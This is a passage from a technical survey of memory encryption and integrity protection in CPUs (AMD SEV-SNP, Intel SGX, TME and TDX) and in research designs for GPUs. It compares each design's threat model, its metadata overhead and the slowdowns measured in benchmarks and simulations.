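SEV-SNP, which AMD introduced with its third-generation EPYC processors in 2021, drops that assumption. AMD wanted a virtual machine reading its private memory to get either the value it last wrote or an error. The processor therefore keeps a table with one entry for every 4 KB page. Each entry names the page's owner, which may be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the security processor. If a virtual machine owns the page, the entry also gives the address at which that machine expects to find it.

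The processor checks the table when it translates an address, and blocks writes from anyone but the owner. It caches the result with the translation, so most accesses need no new lookup. This caching is one reason the table adds much less overhead than SGX's metadata. Another is that the table has one entry per page, while SGX needs a version number for each of the page's 64 blocks.

The hypervisor still controls the mapping from a guest's addresses to physical memory, which gives it another way to replay data. It could place a guest's page at one physical location, move the guest to a second, and later switch back to the first, which still holds the old data. To prevent this, each table entry has a "validated" bit. The processor clears the bit when the hypervisor assigns a page, and only the guest can set it, using a special instruction. If the guest validates each of its addresses only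 once, switching an address to another physical location produces an error.

All these checks take place inside the processor. Suppose a bus probe replaces Tuesday's ciphertext with Monday's as the processor reads it. The processor checks the table, finds that the guest owns the page, and decrypts the old ciphertext to 900. The table controls who can write through the processor, but the attacker changed the data outside it. AMD puts attacks on the memory bus of a running machine out of scope because they are "very complex" and require substantial local access and resources. *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP* (Singh, 2021) also lists attacks on the data buses of a running system among those SEV-SNP does not cover.

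AMD's position on eavesdropping is less clear. Its 2016 slides listed probing the DRAM interface among the attacks that SME and SEV defend against, and Kaplan and colleagues still promised strong protection from snooping in October 2021. That claim is reasonable for an attacker who captures the memory's contents once, for example by freezing a module and removing it, but doubtful for one who watches for hours, because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

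Under SEV-SNP, a malicious hypervisor can watch in this way without touching the hardware. The processor does not check the hypervisor's reads against the table, on the grounds that encryption already hides the data, so the hypervisor can see when the ciphertext at an address changes and when an earlier value returns. In 2022 AMD published guidance for programmers on limiting what this reveals.

### Intel's Total Memory Encryption

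Intel's version, Total Memory Encryption (TME), arrived in server processors with the third generation of Xeon Scalable. It also encrypts all data sent to external memory, using AES-XTS. Intel's current specification (2026) allows 128-bit or 256-bit keys, depending on the processor. The hardware derives the key from a secret in the chip and a value that changes when the machine reboots.

The multi-key form, TME-MK, lets software choose a key for each page. The upper bits of the physical address hold a key number, which the encryption engine uses to look up the key in an internal table. The specification allows up to 15 bits, enough for 32,767 keys, though processors have had far fewer. A technical overview by Intel (2022) lists 64 keys for the third-generation Xeons. In ordinary use, the hypervisor assigns the keys, so TME-MK on its own separates virtual machines from one another but does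 not protect them from the hypervisor.

Intel, like AMD, expects the overall slowdown to be small. But its specification includes a setting that lets ordinary data skip encryption while pages with their own keys stay encrypted, which Intel says avoids the delay of encryption and decryption on some processors. The delay is evidently large enough that some customers would want to avoid it, even on CPUs with a fraction of a GPU's bandwidth.

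### Why Intel dropped the SGX tree

Customers originally used SGX for small secrets, such as passwords and fingerprint data. Some then began putting whole applications into enclaves, which needed far more protected memory than SGX provided. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes how Intel responded when it extended SGX to large servers.

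They saw two ways to enlarge the protected region while keeping the tree. Intel could put more counters on the die, but the protected memory would grow only in proportion to their number. Or it could add levels to the tree, which would increase traffic and the memory the tree takes up.

Johnson and colleagues considered caching and other ways to reduce the traffic, but chose to remove the tree and encrypt enclaves with TME-MK. They described the decision as a trade-off between performance and security, and wrote that the change "reduces the performance impact to a small latency on each memory operation".

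Later simulations support their view of how much the tree slows programs. In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) ran programs from the SPEC 2017 benchmark suite on a simulated processor with several kinds of protection. With SGX's original 128 MB region, performance fell by 83% on average, mostly because of paging. When they set the time taken by paging to zero, the tree alone still reduced performance by 17%. Penglai, an academic design with a tree covering 512 GB, avoided paging but lost 34% to its larger tree. Sunny and colleagues were promoting a competing design, and they simulated only one core with a small counter cache, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real servers.

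Removing the tree greatly increased SGX's capacity. An Intel support page lists a maximum of 256 MB for earlier Xeons and 512 GB per processor from the third generation of Xeon Scalable, or 1 TB in a server with two processors. Intel attributes this two-thousandfold increase per processor mainly to the switch to AES-XTS.

Johnson and colleagues list what Intel gave up in a comparison table. According to the table, the original SGX protects secrecy and integrity and prevents replay, against both software and hardware attacks. The new version no longer protects integrity against hardware attacks or prevents hardware replay. It still protects secrecy, but a footnote says this holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the data is changing. Intel still describes the new enclave memory as "integrity-protected" on its support page, which is true only for software attacks.

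Even protecting against software attacks took extra work without the tree, which had caught some of them. A server's memory configuration is complicated, and a malicious operator might arrange it so that two addresses lead to the same place in DRAM. Software could then use an unprotected address to overwrite an enclave's data. In the original SGX, the MAC check would catch this at the next read. The server version instead uses one spare bit in each block's error-correction storage to record whether the block was last written as enclave memory. If an enclave reads a block that ordinary software wrote, the processor returns a fixed value and disables SGX. The bit cannot detect two enclave addresses that lead to the same place, so trusted firmware checks for such overlaps when the machine starts.

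Intel kept replay protection on the links between processors. In a server with several processors, enclave data sometimes crosses these links, which run outside the processor packages. Engines at both ends encrypt the traffic in counter mode and check it for changes and replays. Protecting a link is much easier than protecting memory because a trusted chip at each end can count the messages, while an ordinary DRAM chip only stores and returns data.

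Intel dropped SGX from the 11th and 12th generations of Core, its ordinary PC processors, without offering the new version as a replacement. Sunny and colleagues point out that Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, whose copy protection depends on SGX, no longer play on new Intel PCs.

### TDX, with and without a MAC

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect whole virtual machines, as SEV-SNP does. TDX reserves a range of TME-MK's key numbers. Only a trusted Intel software module, running in a special processor mode, can create addresses that use those keys, so the hypervisor cannot. An Intel paper (2026) on memory protection for confidential computing describes two TDX settings that differ in how the processor detects that someone has changed a block.

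In the setting called logical integrity, each 64-byte block has an ownership bit. The processor sets the bit when a protected virtual machine writes the block and clears it when other software does. The hypervisor can still overwrite the block, but the virtual machine gets an error when it next reads that block. A hypervisor that tries to read a protected block receives a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext, so it cannot watch for repeated values as it can under SEV-SNP.

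The ownership bit usually fits in the error-correction storage and arrives with the data. Some platforms have no room there, and Intel says these need a separate table in memory. One bit for every 64 bytes adds only 0.2% to the data, or about 0.6 GB for the 288 GB of a Rubin GPU, but reading the table would add traffic whenever the needed part wasn't cached. The bit involves no secret key. It can't reveal a change that an attacker makes on the wires, and Intel claims no physical integrity protection for this setting.

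The other setting, cryptographic integrity, also keeps a MAC for each block in the error-correction storage. Intel's memory protection paper gives the MAC's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others, while Intel's TME specification lists "at least 29b". The processor computes the MAC with a keyed version of SHA-3, a standard hash function, over the ciphertext, the encrypted address and the ownership bit. These inputs and the key fit into the 1,088 bits that the hash function processes at a time, so one pass is enough.

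A random change has about a one in 540 million chance of passing a 29-bit MAC. This is far weaker protection than SGX's 56-bit MAC, but the shorter tag leaves more of the error-correction storage for correcting errors. Intel warns that the MAC still takes space from the error-correcting code and makes the memory less reliable overall. On a module with the classic 64 check bits per block, a 29-bit MAC would take up nearly half of them.

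The MAC does not prevent physical replay. It doesn't include a counter, so an old block and its MAC are still valid if an attacker puts them back. Intel says in its TDX white paper that TDX defends against an attacker who modifies or relocates memory contents, but not against one who physically replays them. The 2026 paper makes a weaker claim about modification, rating cryptographic integrity as only partial protection against physical attacks.

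Intel has also become more cautious about secrecy. Johnson and colleagues answered "Yes" with a footnote in 2021, but the answer is now "Partial" for both TDX settings and for server SGX. An attacker who sees the ciphertext at an address many times can build a dictionary for it, according to the 2026 paper. AES-XTS encrypts a 64-byte block as four separate 16-byte pieces, so the attacker can keep a dictionary for each piece. A piece that holds only a yes or a no has just two ciphertexts. Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into such data, but this defeats the dictionary only if the values change at every write, which takes extra storage. Researchers exploited repeated ciphertexts on real servers in 2025.

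The table compares how well the designs resist an attacker with access to the memory wires. All of them prevent replay by software when set up correctly. The ratings for server SGX and TDX are Intel's latest, and those for SEV-SNP follow from AMD's description of its threat model.

| Design | Secrecy | Detects changes on the wires | Prevents replay on the wires | Extra memory traffic | Capacity |
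|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | yes | yes, 56-bit MAC | yes | 1 to 5 extra accesses per read | 256 MB region at most |
| Server SGX | partial | no | no | none | 512 GB per processor |
| SEV-SNP | partial | no | no | occasional lookups in the page table of owners | all memory |
| TDX, logical integrity | partial | no | no | none if the ownership bit fits in error-correction storage | all memory |
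| TDX, cryptographic integrity | partial | partial, 28- or 29-bit MAC | no | none | all memory |

### Measured slowdowns

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured server SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon processors running Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Running a language model is a useful test of memory encryption because, when the model answers one request at a time, the processor must read nearly all of its weights from memory for every token (roughly a word or part of a word). The weights of the smallest Llama 2 model occupy about 14 GB at two bytes each. The protected region of the original SGX could hold less than 2% of that, even at its largest.

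On a single processor, SGX was 4.8% to 6.2% slower than running the model directly on the machine without protection, and TDX was 5.5% to 10.7% slower. Part of the TDX slowdown comes from running in a virtual machine, which was 1.8% to 5.4% slower even without security features. TDX was 3.0% to 7.0% slower than an ordinary virtual machine. That range is a reasonable upper limit for the slowdown from memory encryption in this test, since it also includes TDX's other checks.

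With two processors, the TDX slowdown rose to 12–24%. Chrapek and colleagues attribute this to the encrypted link between the processors and to drivers that fail to keep a program's data in the memory attached to the processor that uses it. Neither problem comes from encrypting the memory itself.

Chrapek and colleagues did not test AMD's processors, but they cite earlier benchmarks in which AMD's overheads were close to those of TDX. Replay protection would have added much more overhead. In simulations by Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues, a server memory with only AES-XTS encryption was about a fifth faster on average than one with a tree of 64-way nodes, and nearly three times as fast for the program that the tree slowed most.

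### The fastest encrypted CPU memory

The servers in the Llama tests had about 307 GB/s of memory bandwidth per processor. IBM's Power10, a 2021 server processor that also encrypts its main memory in hardware, has a peak of about 409 GB/s. AMD's EPYC 9996 supports memory encryption and reaches 1.64 TB/s with its fastest modules, which appears to be the highest bandwidth at which a CPU is known to encrypt its memory. This figure is the modules' peak rate, not a measurement with encryption on, but Kaplan and colleagues describe the slowdown from AMD's encryption engines as added delay, not lost bandwidth.

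Each of the EPYC's 16 channels carries up to 102 GB/s, which requires 6.4 billion AES operations per second. An HBM4 channel on AMD's MI455X accelerator carries about 61 GB/s, so an encryption engine that can keep up with one of the EPYC's channels is more than fast enough for one of the accelerator's. The accelerator's memory is harder to encrypt because it has 384 channels, 24 times as many.

A few CPUs also use HBM. AMD makes one for Microsoft's Azure cloud, which offers servers with four of these processors and nearly 7 TB/s of total memory bandwidth. Each has about 1.7 TB/s, slightly more than the EPYC 9996. The bandwidth figures don't show whether these processors encrypt their HBM as other EPYC processors encrypt DDR. If they do, they hold the record and are an exception to the general practice of leaving HBM in plaintext.

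Intel's Xeon Max, which went on sale in early 2023, has 64 GB of HBM2E in the package, with up to 1 TB/s of bandwidth, and eight channels for ordinary DDR5 modules. Its owner can run it with HBM alone, use the HBM as a cache for the DDR5, or let software see the two as separate memories. According to Intel's technical overview, neither SGX nor multi-key encryption works in the first two arrangements. In the third, according to Intel's list of processors with SGX, enclave memory "cannot reside in HBM memory, only in standard DDR memory".

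These documents do not specify whether single-key TME covers the HBM. The TME specification says only that some chips will not support encryption for every type of memory, and that the first implementation focused on "traditional DRAM". It also describes a flag that firmware uses to tell the operating system which regions of memory the processor can encrypt, so a particular machine's memory map should show whether its HBM can be encrypted.

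Intel does not explain why it excluded HBM. The HBM controllers may have lacked some of the hardware that SGX needs, perhaps including the encryption engines. This is likelier than Intel's engineers having considered on-package wires too hard to tap, because they could then have let enclaves use HBM without encryption. Plaintext HBM would not by itself have exposed enclaves to other software, since Johnson and colleagues stress that SGX relies on access controls, not encryption, for that isolation. Bandwidth alone does not explain why the engines would be missing, at least with current technology, since AMD now sells a CPU whose encrypted DDR5 is faster than the Xeon Max's HBM.

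## The first GPU designs and measurements, 2018 to 2021

By 2018 a server CPU could encrypt all of its memory, but a program that sent work to a GPU lost that protection. GPUs had no TEE. The driver, which ran on the host machine, controlled all of the GPU's memory and could map one customer's data into another customer's program. The first designs to address this differed on whether the wires between the GPU and its memory needed protection. Graviton left GPU memory unencrypted and controlled who could use it. SEAL and a 2021 study from two American universities encrypted it in simulation and measured the slowdown.

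### Graviton trusts the package

In *Graviton*, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) assumed an attacker who controls the driver, the operating system and the hypervisor, and can open the server. This attacker can listen to the CPU's memory bus and to PCIe, the bus between the CPU and the GPU, but cannot get inside a chip package. Server GPUs of the time had their memory stacked in the package and connected through a silicon interposer. They trusted this memory along with the GPU because they thought it "extremely hard" to open a package and tap the interposer's wires, and easy to tap copper traces on a circuit board. They did no experiment to support this and did not estimate the cost of such an attack. They also excluded attacks by whoever assembles the package, who could insert an extra die between the GPU and its memory.

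Their second reason for avoiding encryption was that an encryption engine and a Merkle tree would use up memory capacity and bandwidth, which they called "already a precious commodity on accelerators". They did not measure this overhead either.

Because the design trusts the GPU's memory, it leaves the cores, address-translation hardware and memory controllers unchanged. Most of the new hardware is in the command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver. It keeps a table in a hidden part of GPU memory, with an 8-byte entry for every 4 KB page that records the page's owner. The table takes 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory. The driver still decides where to put data, but it must go through the command processor to update the page tables, and the command processor blocks any attempt to map a page that belongs to someone else. To release a page, the driver needs a MAC that only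 the page's owner can compute. The table of page owners in AMD's SEV-SNP, introduced three years later, works similarly.

Graviton encrypts data that crosses the PCIe bus. A program in a CPU TEE encrypts the data and sends it to GPU memory. A second program, running on the GPU, checks the ciphertext and overwrites it with plaintext, and the data then remains unencrypted.

Volos and colleagues measured slowdowns of 17% and 33% for training two small neural networks and 26% for a program that prices financial options. The slowdowns came from setting up the protection and encrypting traffic to and from the GPU. For the 17% figure, they emulated a hardware engine for decrypting commands by adding a delay. Their design relied on the premise that memory inside the GPU package can be left unencrypted, but their test cards, a GTX 780 and a GTX Titan Black, had GDDR5 on the circuit board. NVIDIA later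 adopted the same premise for its confidential-computing GPUs.

### SEAL finds a bottleneck

Graviton's premise does not cover GDDR, whose wires run across the circuit board. In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020), Zuo, Hua and colleagues considered GPUs in products that an owner can take apart, such as self-driving cars. Their attacker taps the GDDR bus to steal a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With the weights, a competitor could copy the network, and an attacker could more easily craft inputs that fool it. Zuo and colleagues did not consider tampering, so their design has no MACs or integrity tree.

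They simulated a GeForce GTX 480, a 2010 graphics card with six memory controllers and a 384-bit bus that carries about 177 GB/s. They gave each controller one AES engine with a throughput of 8 GB/s, roughly typical of the published engines they had surveyed. Together, the six engines handled 48 GB/s, or 27% of the memory bandwidth.

Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, ran 45% to 54% slower with encryption. On three complete image-recognition networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34), the GPU completed 30% to 38% fewer instructions per cycle, and each answer took 39% to 60% longer. Counter mode was no faster than direct encryption, which applies AES to the data without counters. Fetching counters increased memory accesses by 31% to 35%, but this barely affected speed because the data was already waiting for AES.

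Zuo and colleagues therefore reduced the amount of data that needed encryption. In a convolutional network, each layer's weights form a grid, and each row of the grid multiplies one channel of the layer's input. Their software adds up the absolute values of the weights in each row and encrypts the half of the rows with the largest sums. Rows with small sums affect the output less, and earlier research had found that a network can regain its accuracy after those rows are removed.

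If a layer computes Y = Xω, an attacker who reads the input X and the output Y from the bus can solve for the weights ω even if the weights are encrypted. SEAL therefore also encrypts every input channel that is multiplied by an encrypted row of weights. It fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the network's final layer, because the attacker may know the network's inputs and outputs.

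Zuo and colleagues tested how much the exposed half reveals by trying to copy the network themselves. They kept the exposed weights fixed, filled in the rest with random numbers and retrained the network, using 5,000 images of their own and 40,000 variations labelled by the victim network. The copy was 94% accurate when the attacker could read every weight, and 75% accurate when the attacker could read none and had to train a network from scratch. With 20% of the weights encrypted, the copy reached 80%, and with 40% or more encrypted, it was about as accurate as the one trained from scratch. Once half the weights were encrypted, inputs crafted to fool the copy fooled the victim no more often than inputs crafted using the network trained from scratch, so the team settled on encrypting 50%.

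The test is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because in some cases the attacker with half the weights did worse than the one with none. An attacker can always ignore what they have read, so the retraining method must have made poor use of the exposed weights, and a better method might recover more. SEAL also leaves many of the network's intermediate results in plaintext. That may be acceptable to a car maker protecting its network, but not to a cloud customer who wants to keep the input private.

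SEAL's other change was to store each counter next to its data, with 8 bytes for every 128-byte line, so one access fetches both. Zuo and colleagues proposed an extra memory chip for the counters, like the error-correction chip on a server module. GDDR cards have no modules, so a real card would need more chips and wires on the board. With both changes, the three networks lost only 5% to 7% of their speed. The conference version, *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2021), kept the same engines and presented partial encryption alone, which made the networks 1.34 to 1.4 times faster than with full encryption.

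### Would more engines have removed it?

Each memory controller in the simulated GTX 480 handles about 30 GB/s, so four 8 GB/s encryption engines per controller, or 24 in total, could keep up with the memory. Zuo and colleagues rejected this as "ruinously costly". They estimated that a single engine takes up over 1 mm² and draws hundreds or thousands of milliwatts, and noted that memory controllers occupy less than a tenth of the die, which ranges from 90 to 600 mm².

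The area figure is doubtful. Their comparison lists one engine, designed by Intel engineers, at 1.1 mm², but *53 Gbps native GF(2⁴)² composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator* (Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues, 2011) gives its area as 0.052 mm², about a twentieth as much. The engine handles 6.6 GB/s and draws 125 milliwatts. Five in each controller would provide 199 GB/s in total, more than the memory's full bandwidth, in about 1.6 mm² and with less than 4 watts. Buffers and key storage would add to that, but the total would still be small for a large GPU. The bottleneck came mostly from the decision to allow only one engine per controller.

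*A Secure Encryption Scheme for Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper with the same lead author, also shows how much the results depend on the assumed encryption engine. In the same simulator, counter mode was more than three times as fast as direct encryption, with a performance loss of only 13% compared with no encryption. Both modes need the same number of AES operations, so counter mode could be that much faster only if the delay of each operation was limiting direct encryption. In the 2020 simulation, the limit was how many operations the engines could complete per second.

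### Encryption with enough engines

*Analyzing Secure Memory Architecture for GPUs* (Yuan, Yudha and colleagues, ISPASS 2021) starts with enough encryption engines to match the bandwidth of the simulated GPU's memory. The GPU is modelled on NVIDIA's Volta, with 80 cores, 6 MB of level-2 cache and 868 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Its memory is divided into 32 partitions, each with its own controller. A pipelined AES engine that accepts 16 bytes per cycle at 850 MHz handles 13.6 GB/s, so two engines in each partition, 64 in total, are enough.

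Unlike Volos and colleagues, they assumed that the attacker can read and alter everything outside the GPU die. Volta's memory is HBM, inside the package, but they did not discuss how an attacker would reach it. They ran 14 programs from standard benchmark suites, including fluid simulation, clustering and graph search, for 4 million cycles each, or about 3.5 milliseconds. Some programs rarely access memory, and others use more than 80% of its bandwidth.

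| Protection | What it gives | Average loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct encryption, 40-cycle delay | secrecy | 1.3% |
| Direct encryption, 160-cycle delay | secrecy | 5.9% |
| Counter mode alone | secrecy, if nobody alters the counters | 33.1% |
| Counter mode and a Bonsai tree | secrecy | 43.9% |
| Counter mode, Bonsai tree and MACs | secrecy, tamper detection, replay protection | 63.5% |
| Direct encryption and MACs | secrecy, tamper detection | 42.7% |
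| Direct encryption, MACs and a Merkle tree | secrecy, tamper detection, replay protection | 71.9% |

With enough encryption engines, direct encryption barely slowed the GPU. Full protection, which includes an integrity tree, made the GPU roughly three times slower with either direct encryption or counter mode. Direct encryption was the slower of the two because it needs a larger tree. For 4 GB of data, its Merkle tree over the MACs takes 17.1 MB, while counter mode's Bonsai tree over the counters takes 2.1 MB, so more of the smaller tree stays in the cache.

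Yuan and colleagues also tried one AES engine per partition instead of two in the design with full protection. Most programs ran at the same speed, and a few ran slightly faster. They concluded that one engine is reasonable, but this holds only while metadata is the bottleneck. With direct encryption alone, AES would support only half of the memory's bandwidth, which is too little for a program that uses 80% of it.

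Their area estimate is also too low. They allowed 0.0036 mm² per engine, or 0.23 mm² for all 64, on a die of 815 mm². They scaled this from the AES circuit in *A 4900-μm2 839-Mb/s Side-Channel Attack-Resistant AES-128 in 14-nm CMOS* (Kumar, Suresh and colleagues, 2020), which was designed to be small and to resist side-channel attacks. That circuit handles 839 megabits per second, about 1/130 of the throughput of the engine in the simulation. The Intel engine is a better basis for the estimate. Supplying 868 GB/s would take 131 copies of it, which would occupy about 7 mm² even in the older 45 nm process, still less than 1% of the die.

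### Where the time went

To find the cause of the slowdown, Yuan and colleagues removed one source of overhead at a time from the fully protected design. Setting the delay of AES and MAC calculations to zero made almost no difference. Giving the GPU perfect metadata caches, which always hold the needed counter, MAC or tree node, brought it close to its unprotected speed. The slowdown therefore came from fetching metadata. On average, MACs made up 26% of all memory requests and counters 22%.

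Their caches had only 2 KB in each partition for each of the three kinds of metadata. Increasing this to 64 KB, for a total of 6 MB, matched the size of the whole level-2 cache but still left an average loss of 46%. Yuan and colleagues partly blame first-time misses, which no cache can avoid. However, unlimited caches, which have only first-time misses, nearly eliminated the loss, so most misses at 6 MB must have been for metadata that the cache had evicted.

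GPU programs often read long stretches of memory only once, so new metadata constantly pushes out old metadata. If counters, MACs and tree nodes share a cache, incoming MACs can push out counters and tree nodes that the GPU still needs. On the simulated GPU, separate caches were faster than a shared cache, which wrote 1.47 times as much metadata back to memory. An earlier study of CPUs had found one shared cache best.

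Dividing cache lines into sectors can also make a GPU request the same metadata more than once. When a program reads a 128-byte line from start to finish, a CPU-style cache records one miss, but a GPU cache records four, one for each 32-byte sector. All four misses need the same line of counters, and if it has not arrived by the second miss, the hardware may request it again. Between 60% and 86% of metadata misses, depending on the kind of metadata, were for lines that had been requested but had not yet arrived. Yuan and colleagues added a list of pending fetches to each metadata cache, so that later requests for a line wait for the first one to return.

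They also fitted MACs to sectors by splitting the usual 8 bytes per 128-byte line into four 2-byte tags, so the GPU can check one sector without reading the other three. A random change has a one in 65,536 chance of passing a 16-bit check, which is far weaker protection than in SGX or even TDX. The slowdowns in the table are therefore for fairly weak tamper detection, and full-length tags would have taken more space and bandwidth.

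### Threads hide delay, but not traffic

A GPU tolerates the delay of AES by doing other work. Each Volta core holds up to 64 groups of 32 threads and switches to another group when one is waiting for memory. A delay of 40 cycles at 850 MHz is 47 nanoseconds, so sustaining 868 GB/s requires another 41 KB of data in transit, or about 16 sectors per core. If the threads in a group read consecutive 4-byte numbers, the group fetches four sectors, so four more waiting groups are enough. A 160-cycle delay requires 16 more groups, which some programs cannot supply. The benchmark nw, which compares DNA sequences, runs too few threads and was one of three programs that lost more than 10% of their performance at that delay.

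Running more threads does not help when the memory bus is full. If a program uses 80% of the bandwidth and every data access brings a metadata access of the same size, it needs 160% and runs at 62% of its original speed at best. The actual losses were often worse, partly because a metadata miss fetches a whole 128-byte line even when the program needs only one 32-byte sector. The same traffic does little harm when the bus is mostly idle. In heartwall, a medical-imaging program, metadata made up 66% of all memory requests, but the program hardly slowed down because it uses less than 1% of the bandwidth.

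Early CPU designs were limited by latency rather than bandwidth. Every read waited for AES, while the programs that Rogers and colleagues simulated left the memory bus idle most of the time. Counter mode uses extra bandwidth to reduce latency, which suited those CPUs but not the simulated Volta. The large losses on GPUs came from copying the CPU design with few changes. By 2023, Yuan had reduced the average loss from full protection to about 2% in simulation, mainly by fetching much less metadata (*Bandwidth-Efficient Secure Memory Designs for GPUs*).

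## Reducing the metadata traffic of protected GPU memory, from 2021

Full protection made the simulated Volta about three times slower because the GPU kept fetching counters, MACs and tree nodes. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers published four designs that reduce these fetches. All four start from split counters and a Bonsai Merkle tree, and each exploits some regularity in how GPU programs read and write memory. The teams were thinking mainly of GDDR, and they disagreed about whether HBM needs protection.

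### One counter for many blocks

A GPU program usually copies its input from the CPU and then runs a series of kernels, functions that thousands of threads execute at once. Many kernels sweep through whole arrays, so they write every block of an array equally often, and the blocks' counters end up with the same value. Na, Lee and colleagues, in *Common Counters* (2021), checked this on real GPUs by recording every access to memory. In standard benchmarks, 61.6% of 32 KB chunks had received the same number of writes in every block. In seven larger applications, including image-recognition networks and a fluid simulation, the share was 59.6%. It fell to less than a third for 2 MB chunks. No program had more than five different counter values among its uniform chunks. (These figures count writes by the GPU's cores. A counter changes only when data leaves the level-2 cache for memory, which happens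 less often.)

The 2021 design keeps the ordinary counters and tree but adds a shortcut. The GPU holds up to 15 common counter values on the chip for each program. A map has a 4-bit entry for each 128 KB segment of memory, which identifies the common value that applies to the segment or marks that none does. The map is stored in GPU memory, and a 1 KB cache of it on the chip covers 256 MB of data, while 16 KB of ordinary split counters cover 2 MB. For the 288 GB of a Rubin GPU, the entire map would take about 1.1 MB, so it could stay on the chip.

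Suppose a program uses two segments, A for a neural network's weights and B for intermediate results. Each has 1,024 blocks of 128 bytes. The GPU gives the program a new key and sets the counters of all its blocks to 0. The CPU then copies data into both segments, which raises every counter to 1. The GPU scans the counters, stores 1 as a common value and points both segments' map entries to it.

The first kernel reads A and overwrites all of B. As soon as the GPU writes one block of B to memory with a counter of 2, it marks B's map entry invalid. When the kernel ends, all of B's counters are 2, so the GPU adds 2 to the common values and points B's entry to it. A second kernel that reads both segments now needs two 4-bit entries. Without the map, it would need 16 lines of counters, plus the tree nodes to verify them. If a third kernel changes just one block of B, that block's counter becomes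 3 while the others stay at 2. B's entry then remains invalid, and the GPU uses the ordinary counters for that segment again.

The new key is necessary because restarting the counters at 0 under an old key would repeat keystreams. Replaying an old block still fails because its MAC was computed with an old counter. But the map is in exposed memory, so the GPU has to verify the entries it fetches. Otherwise an attacker could restore an old map entry and the old data that matches it.

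Na and colleagues simulated NVIDIA's TITAN X Pascal, which has GDDR5X memory, running 28 programs. Split counters and MACs reduced the performance of seven memory-intensive programs by 45% to 78%. Removing only the MAC traffic helped these programs little, because they still had to wait for counters. With MACs kept in the error-correction storage, as in Synergy, the average performance loss over all 28 programs was 20.7% with split counters, 11.5% with Morphable Counters and 2.9% with common counters. Scanning the counters took less than 0.4% of the running time in the programs they measured.

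The 2.9% loss depends on the MACs arriving with the data. When the GPU had to fetch them separately, the loss with common counters was 13.9%, which is the more realistic figure for a GDDR card. According to NVIDIA's documentation, quoted by Yuan, Awad and colleagues in *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs* (2022), turning on error correction on a GDDR card uses 6.25% of the capacity and about 20% of the bandwidth, because the check bits travel over the same wires as the data.

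### Separate metadata for each partition

Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021) found in *PSSM* that a GPU fetches the same metadata many times because it spreads consecutive addresses over many memory controllers. Their simulated Volta has 32 partitions, each with its own controller, and consecutive addresses move to another partition every 256 bytes, or two blocks. One line of split counters covers 128 consecutive blocks. If the partitions take turns, each holds four of those blocks, so all 32 fetch and cache the same line, and each uses only 4 of its 128 counters. When a minor counter overflows, the major counter also has to change in all 32 copies, but the partitions have no link to one another.

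One option is to keep each 16 KB of data in a single partition. In simulation, this slowed even an unprotected GPU by almost 29%, because many cores waited for the same controller.

PSSM leaves the data where it is and renumbers the blocks within each partition. If the partitions take turns holding two consecutive blocks, the first one holds blocks 0, 1, 64, 65, 128, 129 and so on. PSSM numbers these 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and uses the local numbers to find counters, MACs and tree nodes. All 128 counters in a line then belong to the same partition. Each partition has its own, smaller tree, with the root in its controller. Since every partition has a block 0, the AES input must also include the partition's number, or blocks in different partitions could share a keystream. On AMD's MI455X, with one partition for each of its 384 channels, PSSM would need 384 trees covering about 1.1 GB each.

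PSSM also rearranges the counters to suit 32-byte sectors. An ordinary line of split counters has its major counter in the first sector, so the GPU must fetch two sectors to use most of the minor counters. In PSSM, every sector has a 32-bit major counter and 32 minor counters of 7 bits each. When a minor counter overflows, the GPU has to re-encrypt 32 blocks instead of 128. Checking counters against the tree still requires the whole line, so with full protection the new layout mostly saves writes.

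For encryption alone, without MACs or a tree, PSSM reduced the average loss from 29.5% to 5.2%. That is no better than direct encryption, which uses no counters and lost 1.3% to 5.9% in the same group's earlier simulations, depending on the AES delay. PSSM's counters are therefore worthwhile only when combined with MACs and a tree.

The 5.2% average loss also implies faster AES hardware than in the earlier study. If each partition had one engine running at the earlier rate, the three test programs that use about 80% of the memory's bandwidth would have been enough to raise the average loss to about 7%.

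### A MAC for each sector or for each line

Once PSSM had removed the duplicate metadata, MACs caused most of the remaining loss. A GPU can store an 8-byte MAC for every 32-byte sector or for every 128-byte line. It fetches at least 32 bytes at a time, enough for four MACs, which cover one line of data if each sector has its own MAC and four lines if each line has one. The table shows how much the GPU fetches in two cases when none of the MACs are cached.

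| What the program reads | Data it needs | Fetched with a MAC per sector | Fetched with a MAC per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines in a row | 512 bytes | 512 of data + 128 of MACs = 640 | 512 of data + 32 of MACs = 544 |
| One sector in each of four distant lines | 128 bytes | 128 of data + 128 of MACs = 256 | 512 of data + 128 of MACs = 640 |

Using one MAC per line therefore reduces traffic for consecutive data but increases it for scattered data. Writes can also cause extra fetches, because a GPU that changes one sector needs the other three to calculate the line's new MAC.

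GPU programs read mostly consecutive data, so one MAC per line performs better on average than one per sector. In the PSSM simulations, performance fell by 42.0% with an 8-byte MAC per sector and by 19.1% with one per line. Fetching whole lines had little effect on most programs, but it slowed kmeans, a clustering program with scattered accesses. The unimproved design lost 59.2%, even with MACs of only 2 bytes per sector.

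Shortening the MACs to 4 bytes reduced the losses further, to 31.1% per sector and 16.8% per line. A random change then has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing the check. Yuan, Solihin and Zhou considered this enough because a GPU would reboot after a failure, and because each kernel runs briefly and under a new key.

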